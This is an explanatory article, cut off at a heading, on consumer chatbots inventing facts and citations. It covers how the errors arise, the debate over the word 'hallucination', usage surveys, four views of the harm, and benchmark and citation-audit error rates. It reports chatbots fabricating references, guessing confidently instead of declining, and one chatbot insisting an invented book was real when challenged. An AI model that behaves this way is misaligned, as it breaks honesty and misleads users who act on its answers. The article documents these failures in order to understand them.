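# Fabricated citations and invented facts in consumer chatbots

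## What chatbots invent and what people ask them

Consumer chatbots are general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta AI, that the public uses directly, without a professional checking the answers before people act on them. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some contain invented facts, such as a book that doesn't exist or a crime that a real person never committed. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, gives an example. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all of them wrong. It also gave three different wrong dates for his birthday.

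Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the chatbots' answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind the post, and some details differ slightly from the post. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, was asked for Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Three chatbots each gave a different title for his dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek gave a 2005 Harvard thesis on algebraic methods, and Llama, a model from Meta, gave a 2007 MIT thesis on learning and playing games. Kalai's real dissertation dates from 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web. These models, from spring 2025, have since been superseded, but the example is still useful because every wrong answer looks like a right one.

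A language model, the program inside a chatbot, writes by computing how likely each possible next piece of text, called a token, is to follow the text so far. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical token at three-quarters of an English word. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model in two stages. They first adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. They then push it towards responses that count as good.

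In the first stage of training, the model learns patterns from text that isn't labelled true or false. According to OpenAI, large models rarely make mistakes with spelling or brackets because both follow patterns, but birthdays don't. Millions of labelled photos can teach a program to tell cats from dogs, but no number of photos will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

Scholarly references have a very regular form: surname, initials, year, title, journal, volume, pages. A model trained on a great many references almost always reproduces that form, and fills it with surnames and title words that are common in the field. But whether a particular author wrote a particular paper in a particular year is an arbitrary fact. The model gives the real reference if it learned that fact well from its training text, and otherwise produces a false one that is just as well formed. The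 second stage of training could in principle teach the model to leave a blank instead, but the usual grading rewards guessing.

### Kinds of error

A fabricated citation is a reference to something that does not exist. In ChatGPT's early days, a user asked it about "dynamic canonicity", a made-up idea that the user attributed to Harold Coward, a real scholar of religion. ChatGPT cited a nonexistent book by Coward on the subject, with a title and subtitle, and continued to say the book was real when challenged.

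A corrupted citation refers to a real work but gets the details wrong. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), the errors are usually in the author names, title, year, venue, or DOI (the permanent identifier a publisher gives an article). If only the year is wrong, a reader will still find the paper with some extra effort. The more details are wrong, the less a corrupted citation differs from a fabricated one. ChatGPT's answer about Kalai is a corrupted citation of a sort, since he did write a dissertation, but the title and year are both wrong, which leaves a reader little to search for.

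Misattribution, in which a chatbot credits a real source with something it does not contain, is harder to catch because the reference itself may be perfect. In 2023 ChatGPT summarised a lawsuit brought by an American gun-rights group against a state attorney general as a case accusing a radio host of embezzlement, a claim that appears nowhere in the complaint.

Two counts from 2026 seem to conflict on whether bad references are mostly invented or mostly garbled. Ansari checked by hand 100 false references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 66 were total fabrications and 27 were partly corrupted, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references written by models and classed only 6% of the unverified ones as outright fabrications.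 Another 31% were near misses, and 58% were probably real papers that the matching software had narrowly failed to confirm. The paper concludes that models mostly distort references and seldom invent them.

That conclusion relies heavily on the method. Ansari started from references already known to be false, while the audit started from every item its software could not verify and scored each by how closely it resembled a real publication. An invented title made of a field's common terms will nearly always resemble a real one, so the audit's 6% is probably too low as an estimate of invention. Ansari's 66% covers only fakes that were published and then caught.

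Factual errors also differ in kind. The birthday a model gave for Kalai is an invented fact, a specific detail that the model produced with no source behind it. Other answers are outdated, meaning that they were once true. In June 2026 de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put American voters' questions to models from six developers, and DeepSeek's answered some of them with dates from the 2024 election. Chatbots also sometimes accurately repeat a false source. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes how Google's AI search results recommended putting non-toxic glue on pizza to stop the cheese sliding off, apparently repeating an old joke from the forum Reddit as real advice.

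It can be impossible to tell from a chatbot's answer alone whether it invented a fact or got a real one wrong. In the election study, Meta's model Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day 2026 as 4 November instead of 3 November. It may have invented the date, or it may have attached a new year to the date of the 2025 elections, which were held on 4 November. De la Fuente and colleagues did not try to settle such cases. Their category for inaccurate answers includes invented deadlines and contacts along with anything else that contradicts the official rules.

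Definitions of hallucination also differ, which affects how to read any published error rate. OpenAI counts every plausible but false statement from a language model, which includes the glue recipe if anyone finds it plausible. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative that counts only output with no basis in the training data or the user's prompt, which would exclude a copied joke. Many researchers also use the word for answers that contradict the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, several chatbots of early 2025 gave numbers from 2 to 7, a counting error that has little to do with made-up books.

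### Memory and search

The chatbot gave all the Kalai answers from memory, using only what training had left in the model's internal numbers. The training text ends at the date the developers stopped collecting it. Because the internal numbers are not a store of documents, a reference from memory is a reconstruction even when it is correct.

When a chatbot uses search, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine, copies text from the pages it finds into the model's input, and then has the model write an answer, usually with links. The model still produces one likely piece of text after another, but the title or date is now in the input, and copying it is much easier than reconstructing it.

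Web search changes which errors are likely. A link taken from a search result will normally lead to a real page, but the page may be old or wrong, or the answer may credit it with something it does not contain. De la Fuente and colleagues turned on web search for every model, and DeepSeek still gave the 2024 dates. Their institute had earlier found that hostile actors can influence chatbots by targeting "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is sparse.

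Users do not always know whether a chatbot searched the web or answered from memory, since chatbots that can search may not do so for every question. Links in the text are the most visible sign of a search, but they are not proof, because a model can also write a web address from memory.

### The quarrel over "hallucination"

Many researchers dislike "hallucination", the field's usual word for these errors. In computer vision in the 2000s, the word had a somewhat positive meaning, which was adding plausible detail to a poor image. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy applied it to a small language model that had produced a wrong citation link, which was one of the word's earlier uses for machine-written text.

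One objection to the word "hallucination" is that it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Kalai and colleagues concede this but use the word anyway. The computer scientist Mary Shaw has a more practical objection, that the term makes plain errors sound like charming quirks of the system.

"Confabulation" was originally a medical term for patients with brain damage filling gaps in their memory with false accounts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) proposes reserving it for answers that stay wrong whatever one changes when asking, presumably because the model has no usable memory of the fact. It calls errors on facts that the model does hold "semantic illusions", after the old trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People readily answer "two", though they know that it was Noah.

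The third candidate is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that everything a language model writes fits this description, including its true sentences. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats hallucination as one of several forms of bullshit, another being paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

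*Hallucinating with AI* recounts a 2025 reply by Gunkel and Coghlan to people who prefer "bullshit" because "hallucination" humanises the machine. They argued that "bullshit" humanises it just as much. The word implies indifference to truth, which is an attitude. Kalai and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is accurate, which is hard to reconcile with complete indifference to truth. For made-up references, "confabulation" seems the best fit of the three terms, since it describes both a gap and what fills it. But "hallucination" is the most common term, and most of the published measurements use it.

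### What people ask

Invented answers matter because many people ask chatbots for facts. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 42% of all adults, or roughly six in seven chatbot users. Medical advice stood at 20% and news at 13%. ChatGPT was the most widely used chatbot, at 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. The survey also found that 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so more people see machine-written answers than use chatbots.

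The pattern extends beyond the United States. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers six countries, found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% in a year. Weekly use for finding information more than doubled, to 24% of people, and overtook making images and text as the main use.

Surveys depend on what people remember and admit. Chatterji and colleagues, a team largely from OpenAI, instead ran an automated classifier over about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations sampled from May 2024 to June 2025. No person read the conversations. The sample covers adults on consumer plans and excludes business accounts.

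| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | about 29% | about 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |

"Seeking information" here means asking for facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A marathon training plan counts as practical guidance. Training plans, health tips and homework help are also full of factual claims, so 24% underestimates how often people rely on a chatbot to get something right. By a broader measure, 49% of messages were "asking", meaning the user wanted information or advice rather than a finished piece of work. Messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73% of the total in a year.

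ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and handled about 2.6 billion messages a day that June. A 24% share of those messages is over 600 million requests for information a day. The audience has since grown to more than 1 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), a release of usage data from August, emphasizes that people hand ChatGPT whole tasks at work, but asking is still the largest category outside work.

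OpenAI's classifier sorts messages into 24 categories, including recipes, translation and small talk, but none of them counts requests for references. The usage data therefore don't show how many people ask a chatbot for a reading list or a court case.

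## Four views of how much invented answers matter

Hardly anyone denies that chatbots invent things, and their makers tell customers so. People disagree about how serious the problem is. One view is that the flaw is shrinking and that a warned user can manage it. A second is that its seriousness depends on where people use the answer. A third is that small falsehoods do their damage by adding up. A fourth is that developers built the flaw in by rewarding guesses. These views overlap. For example, OpenAI tells users to check what ChatGPT writes, while its own researchers made the main case for blaming the way developers grade models.

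### A shrinking flaw that a warned user can manage

The chatbot makers set out this view on their help pages. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the errors to expect, and advises people to use ChatGPT "as a first draft, not a final source". Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* attributes the problem to "current limitations" of the technology, which suggests they are temporary. For now, it says, users shouldn't treat Claude as their only source of truth and should carefully examine any high-stakes advice.

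Both companies recommend opening the links in an answer based on web search, because a chatbot can misreport the pages it cites. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that mistakes are more likely when a question is ambiguous, involves very specific details, or requires recent information.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the company's podcast in 2025 that he found it interesting that people trust ChatGPT so much, given that AI hallucinates. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said, as NDTV reported. That August, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI would keep telling users to double-check its answers until it is provably more reliable than a human expert in every field, according to the Free Press Journal. Until then, he expected people to use it as a second opinion. GPT-5, the new model at the time, still made errors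 around 10% of the time, according to Telangana Today's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* (2025).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went furthest. In May 2025 he said that the answer depends on how you measure hallucination, but that he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". People often repeat the line without its context. BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* reports that Amodei was arguing that hallucination doesn't stand in the way of human-level AI. He was not discussing whether the public can safely rely on a chatbot.

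Still, his remark points to the best argument on this side, which is that the fair comparison for a chatbot is whatever the user would otherwise have consulted. Friends misremember, guidebooks go out of date, and people on forums are often confidently wrong. For many questions, the user would have no other answer. If a chatbot is right more often than the alternative, people are better informed with it than without it, even though it invents some answers.

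The "surprising ways" weaken this argument, however. Most people have a lifetime of practice at telling when a friend is bluffing, and a reader who found the glue-on-pizza recipe on Reddit would have known from the context that it was a joke. Chatbot answers usually have no such clues, so a chatbot could be wrong less often than a friend and still mislead people more.

Some people outside the AI companies also favor warning users. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) quotes Tim Sanders, a vice president at the software marketplace G2 and an executive fellow at Harvard Business School, who thinks people should use generative AI twice as much as they do. He says hallucinations would be less of a concern if users understood that the technology makes predictions and does not verify facts, and he advises them to "trust, but verify". The programmer Simon Willison was less optimistic.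 In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (2023), he called the falsehoods a serious bug that nobody had managed to fix, and he thought warning the public was more urgent than arguing over what to call them.

All of this depends on users reading the warnings and acting on them. Axios wrote in the same article that new evidence appears every week that they don't.

Warnings also protect the company that issues them. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, people use ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk" and must check it before using or sharing it. OpenAI excludes liability for indirect losses and caps its other liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For free users, the cap is $100, where the law allows it.

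Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) found that Microsoft went further, describing its Copilot chatbot in its terms as "for entertainment purposes only" while promoting it heavily to businesses. Windows Central reported that Microsoft called this "legacy language" from Copilot's early days in the Bing search engine and promised to change it. This suggests that even Microsoft had stopped paying attention to the disclaimer.

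### It depends on the setting

One view is that lawmakers should save strict duties for medicine and other fields where errors do serious harm, since a wrong drug dose can kill. On this view, ordinary chat needs little more than a notice, because an error like a wrong film release date does almost no harm.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows this logic. It sorts AI by risk:

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
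|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring | Banned |
| High risk | Hiring, credit scoring, exam grading, many medical devices | Risk management, human oversight, an appropriate and declared level of accuracy |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No new duties |

Under separate rules, developers of the general-purpose models inside chatbots must document the models and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. None of these rules sets an accuracy standard for everyday answers. The Act also requires a notice that people are talking to a machine, but this is weaker than the makers' own notices because it doesn't cover how often the machine is wrong.

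OpenAI's terms similarly bar users from relying on output about a person for decisions that could seriously affect that person, such as those on credit, jobs, housing, insurance or medical care. Many of these are high-risk uses under the Act.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan offers a finer test in *On using generative AI for work despite the risk of errors*, a passage reposted by Willison. An error-prone tool is still worth using if checking its output is quicker than doing the job yourself. For example, finding a product that meets a list of specifications is slow, but checking a suggested product is fast. In many other uses, such as getting suggestions or criticism of an idea, errors don't matter. Narayanan was writing about work, but the test also applies to private use. A quick catalogue search exposes a fabricated book title, but a misattribution can take an hour's reading to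 expose, in which case the chatbot saves no time.

This view is hard to apply to consumer chatbots because they have no fixed setting. Someone can ask about a film and then about a drug in the same window. The AI Act's tiers fit a product with one job much better than one with many uses, because the tier depends largely on a system's intended purpose, meaning what its provider says it is for. Under the Act, a general assistant isn't a medical device merely because people ask it about their symptoms, yet one in five American adults told Pew that they use chatbots for medical advice. The European Commission proposed the tiers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later.

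### Small falsehoods that add up

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) of the Oxford Internet Institute argue that this way of ranking harms misses the main one. They worry less about glaring inventions than about subtle errors, oversimplifications and slanted answers given in a confident tone, which they call "careless speech".

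Their definition has two parts. The text must answer a factual prompt in a form that an average user would reasonably take as true. "What is the best way to cook a steak?" counts as factual, because a good answer depends on real cooking techniques. The text must also have at least one of seven defects:

- false or invented facts
- sources drawn from only one side of a debate
- missing context
- no sign of uncertainty
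- no references
- references that do not come from the works they cite
- inaccurate summaries of the works they cite

That is far broader than hallucination, since an entirely true answer can still qualify if it leaves out something important. One of their examples has several of the defects. In December 2023 they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted, though he never had been. Bing described a scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times* article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump. It had mixed up the article's facts about the two men.

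Someone who believes an invented answer suffers what the paper calls the harm of being misinformed. Existing law deals with some of the consequences, such as defamation or financial loss. The larger harm is collective and builds slowly. Models are more likely to repeat what appears most often in their training text, so majority accounts of history and science crowd out minority ones. People then publish the output and developers train new models on it, which repeat the errors.

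Much of this argument's strength comes from the scale of use. ChatGPT receives 600 million requests for information a day. If 1% of its answers to them contained an invented fact (a percentage chosen only for easy arithmetic), that would be 6 million such answers a day, nearly all with errors too minor for anyone to report.

The errors also affect some people more than others. Wachter and colleagues point out that spotting an error takes expertise, time and the willingness to look. People mostly ask about things they don't already know, so they often lack the knowledge to catch a mistake.

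Wachter and colleagues are unconvinced by the makers' reassurances. They describe the disclaimers as easy to miss and placed next to marketing that encourages people to believe the answers. They also reject the idea that more and better data will solve the problem. They call models "incidental truth tellers", which are right when the training text and human feedback happen to favour the truth. A complete fix would require checking answers against an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge, which nobody has.

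So they propose a legal duty to reduce careless speech. They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, and those mostly bind particular professions or state institutions. The precedent they find most promising is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. According to the University of Oxford (2024), the proposal would mean being open about training data and limitations, and building fact-checking and confidence scores into the answers. Wachter said that current incentives reward cutting liability and maximising profit "rather than making the technology more truthful".

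The paper makes a conceptual and legal argument, and it concedes that the extent of the harm is not yet well understood and is hard to measure. This makes its claim hard to refute, but also hard to weigh against the benefit of a quick answer. Its examples come from 2023 chatbots, and search has since made missing references less of a problem. The paper also says that models have no internal conception of confidence, which fits poorly with the signals of accuracy that researchers have found inside them.

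Public broadcasters also worry about slow damage, but they expect it to take a different form. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reported in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that a BBC-led study by 22 public broadcasters found significant problems in 45% of AI answers about the news. Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, fears that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", and that this can deter them from taking part in democracy. Wachter and colleagues fear that people will trust chatbots too much. Both could happen, to different people or on different subjects, but stronger warnings would help with excess trust and might deepen general distrust.

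The EBU and its members are asking regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. This is a more modest demand than a new duty to tell the truth. They have a stake in the outcome because chatbots increasingly stand between them and their audiences, but the BBC's head of generative AI said the broadcasters want these tools to succeed.

### A fault in the design

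Kalai and colleagues agree with Wachter and colleagues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. But they argue that chatbots don't have to invent answers, since a model can decline to answer. They say chatbots guess because most of the tests developers use to judge them give a point for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much this can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, they scored as follows:

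| | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave fewer right answers than the older one, so a ranking by right answers alone would put it second, but it also gave about a third as many wrong answers. This is one test of one pair of small models, but it complicates the makers' account of steady progress. The newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer more often, and developers could presumably have trained models to do that sooner.

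Sanders, who is relaxed about hallucination, told Axios that chatbots could show how confident the model is in each response, but that their makers have no real incentive to add this. "Accuracy costs money," he said. "Being helpful drives adoption." A chatbot that declined half of all questions might well lose its users to one that guessed.

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to give Claude explicit permission to say "I don't know", which it says can "drastically reduce false information". A consumer could type the same instruction, but would first have to know that it helps.

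The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater take a harsher view. They argue that the fault is more basic than the grading, because nobody designed these systems to represent the world. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to convey the truth. If it does have something like intentions, they come from its design, which is meant to produce text that passes for human writing. Either way, they conclude, its output is at least "soft bullshit", which requires Frankfurt's indifference to truth but no intent to mislead.

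Hicks, Humphries and Slater respond to the objection that a rock also has no concern for truth, yet isn't considered a bullshitter. They answer that a rock doesn't produce sentences that look like claims. They also suggest, more tentatively, that ChatGPT produces "hard bullshit", which requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, because ChatGPT's function is to come across as an ordinary partner in conversation. This suggestion depends on contested theories of mind, as they admit, but the rest of their argument does not.

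Hicks, Humphries and Slater expected little improvement from giving chatbots access to real sources. Access ought to fix a chatbot that misperceives the world, but they expected a system built to be convincing to use the sources to become more convincing. They wrote in 2024, and their evidence came from early attempts to connect chatbots to search engines and mathematical software.

Wachter and colleagues offer what is probably the best objection. They argue that the charge of bullshit fits a raw text predictor, but that developers now train chatbots under constraints that include truthfulness, so indifference to truth no longer fully describes them. The effect on users also matters. If a model learns to write "I don't know" only because developers reward it, that doesn't prove it cares about truth, but the answer would serve someone who wanted to know Kalai's birthday just as well as the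 same answer from a model that did care.

### Where the views part

Part of the quarrel is about values. No measurement will settle how many trivial errors weigh as much as one serious injury, or how much checking a company may fairly leave to its customers. But each view also rests on claims that evidence can test:

1. **How often do chatbots invent things from memory?** The makers need the rate to be low and falling. Wachter and colleagues can live with a low rate, because the volume is so large.
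2. **How much does web search fix?** The makers recommend it, while Hicks, Humphries and Slater expected it to disappoint.
3. **Who pays for invented references?** A warning on the chatbot's screen does nothing for a librarian or judge who meets the reference later, in someone else's work.
4. **What do invented facts cost in daily life?** If light rules are enough for ordinary chat, serious losses there should be rare.
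5. **Do people notice?** "Trust, but verify" fails if users don't verify, or if they check and still miss the error.
6. **Are the stakes really higher in business reports and clinical care?** The errors may do more harm there, but a professional is also more likely to catch them.
7. **Could a chatbot decline instead of guessing?** If it could, and people would still use it, then warnings are a poor substitute for a repair that the makers could carry out themselves.

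## How often chatbots invent facts and references from memory

The error rate depends mostly on what people ask. Any chatbot can name the capital of France from memory, but DeepSeek got Kalai's birthday wrong in all three attempts. A published error rate therefore means little unless readers know which questions were asked, and its arithmetic sometimes needs checking.

### Facts

The most current test of facts is AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs on new models as they come out. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the first version by having software write 6,000 questions from authoritative publications on 42 subjects, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know. The questions include how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis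 in adult males, and which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law.

The models have no search engine or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then grades each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For example, one question is about the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

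Artificial Analysis publishes three main figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right.
- The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It runs from -100 to 100, and a model neither gains nor loses points by declining to answer.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that weren't right, including partly right answers and refusals.

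The last figure, the hallucination rate, covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it isn't the share of all answers that are false. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for this Google model, but also called it the most accurate model in testing. The 91% means that when the model didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one anyway.

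In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a new version of AA-Omniscience with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed 600 that it had published, and fixed ambiguous ones. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads the results in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

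The model with the best net score got 79% of answers right and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. In total, 21% were not right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those that were wrong, was about 57% (12 out of 21). Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

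Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions. That is at most about a third as many wrong answers as Claude Fable 5.2 gave, but Carbon's net score is also lower, so it must have given fewer right answers.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model's answers are reliable. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranked third with a rate of 8%. Suppose it knew 5% of the answers. It would then have given wrong answers to 8% of the other 95%, or 7.6% of all questions, so more of its answers would be wrong than right. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would also have come fourth out of 36 models by net score in 2025.

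For someone who has just read an answer, the most useful number is the share of attempted answers that are wrong. For Claude Fable 5.2 this is 12% or 13%, about one in eight. The hallucination rate matters more to people who often ask questions the model can't answer correctly. Someone researching the history of a small village will ask such questions constantly, while someone looking up famous battles rarely will. The village researcher is probably better off with a model that declines to answer them.

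The one-in-eight error rate does not apply to everyday chat. The test questions are deliberately hard, and most of what people ask is easier. But the test also includes an instruction to decline when unsure, which few users give, and the leading result comes from an expensive setting that many users will never use.

Scores have risen quickly since the test came out in November 2025, when only three models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, with 36% right and therefore about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got 39% right but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so about half of all its answers were wrong. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the top score, 33, according to Artificial Analysis. The current top score of 67 isn't directly comparable because the questions have changed, but most models score lower on the new questions than on the old ones, so the change can't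 explain the rise.

This supports the makers' claim that the flaw is shrinking. But the same arithmetic gives Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of about 49%, compared with 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two models were tested on different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's best model makes fewer errors mainly because it has more knowledge, and that it still guesses about as often when it lacks the answer. Google's Gemini 4 models guess far less often.

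### References

References are harder than single facts. Each one combines several arbitrary details, and people usually ask for a whole list.

On 10 March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi tested the paid web versions of ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek with search switched off (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). They asked each chatbot for exactly ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for conditions such as brain injury and stroke, and told it not to fabricate anything. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had written them.

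| Model | References with any error | References that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

The middle column includes nonexistent references as well as errors as small as a typo in an author's name. DeepSeek failed badly on Kalai's birthday but did far better than the others here, so a model's record on one kind of fact is a poor guide to its record on another. Search also makes a large difference. Around the same time, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% of references were fabricated when ChatGPT could search, though its questions were about orthopaedics.

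M.Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, covered more models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models without search and used software to look for each one in three scholarly databases. The share the software could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the ten were small, cheap models, and Naser deliberately left out the largest models.

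These rates need one correction that lowers them and another that raises them. The first is needed because the software's strict matching rejected near-matches that are probably real papers. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and 71 were real. If all the near-matches count as real, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

The audit reports that 74.1% of references failed when the prompt asked for "recent" work and 55.0% when it asked for "seminal" work. But the table of models adds up to an overall failure rate of 41.7%. That is lower than both figures, so the total must include other references that failed much less often.

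They probably came from prompts in which Naser gave the models a list of papers and told them to pick five, which requires only copying. The numbers fit this explanation. The memory prompts asked for at least eight references, and the number of responses suggests that Naser used about as many prompts of each kind. A model that followed the instructions would then give eight references from memory for every five it copied. If about 65% of the references from memory failed and none of the copied ones did, the overall rate would be 40%, close to the actual 41.7%.

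So the table probably understates how often these models failed when they relied on memory. With both corrections, the estimated failure rate from memory is roughly 28%. This is in line with Seifi and Seyfi's results, where 28% of references across the three chatbots they tested did not exist.

The copied references also cast doubt on the ranking. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references, about half as many as most of the others. If it picked five papers from every list, it copied about 3,000 references and produced only about 500 from memory, less than one per request. Its 11.4% score would then mostly measure how well it copies. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may cite only when they are confident, but the table can't confirm this or show that GPT-5-mini remembers papers better than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 45.3%.

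Larger models fabricate references too. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produce 375,440 references in 40 fields of computer science. Between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. The study checked only whether the title closely matched a real one, so a reference with the right title and the wrong authors would pass. Even so, about half of the machine-written references failed, compared with 0.4% of references taken from published papers.

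Chatbots did better on well-known medical guidelines. In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (*Medical Science Monitor*, 2026), Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues asked three versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini, dating from 2024 and 2025, for papers on 25 ear, nose and throat guidelines, without specifying how many. They repeated the questions on three consecutive days and received 1,947 references. Depending on the version and the day, 1% to 22% of ChatGPT's references and 0% to 26% of Gemini's were totally false. The best version, ChatGPT-4.1 with search, gave fully accurate references only 51% of the time.

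The answers also changed from day to day. Each topic came from one widely cited guideline paper, which a good answer would normally include. Each version of ChatGPT gave that paper on all three days for at most 20% of the topics, and each version of Gemini did so for at most 16%.

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short student papers on 42 broad topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023). They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. One GPT-3.5 paper included a note that its bibliography entries were samples and "not meant to represent actual sources".

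Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders. Of the 176 references it gave, 35 (20%) did not exist. Of the 141 real ones, 64 had errors, most often in the DOI.

The rates for OpenAI's models (18% in 2023, 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026) don't show a worsening trend, because the testers covered different subjects (Stonehenge, psychiatry and intensive care) and asked for different things. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* puts fabrication rates across the literature at anywhere from 18% to 95%. Studies differ in how they ask for references, how many details they check, and what they count as a hallucination. Comparisons within a single study, such as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are safer.

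None of these reference tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models are likely to do somewhat better on references, given the gains on AA-Omniscience, because a model that recalls more facts probably recalls more papers too. But the models that made those gains still differ greatly in how readily they guess.

### What makes invention more likely

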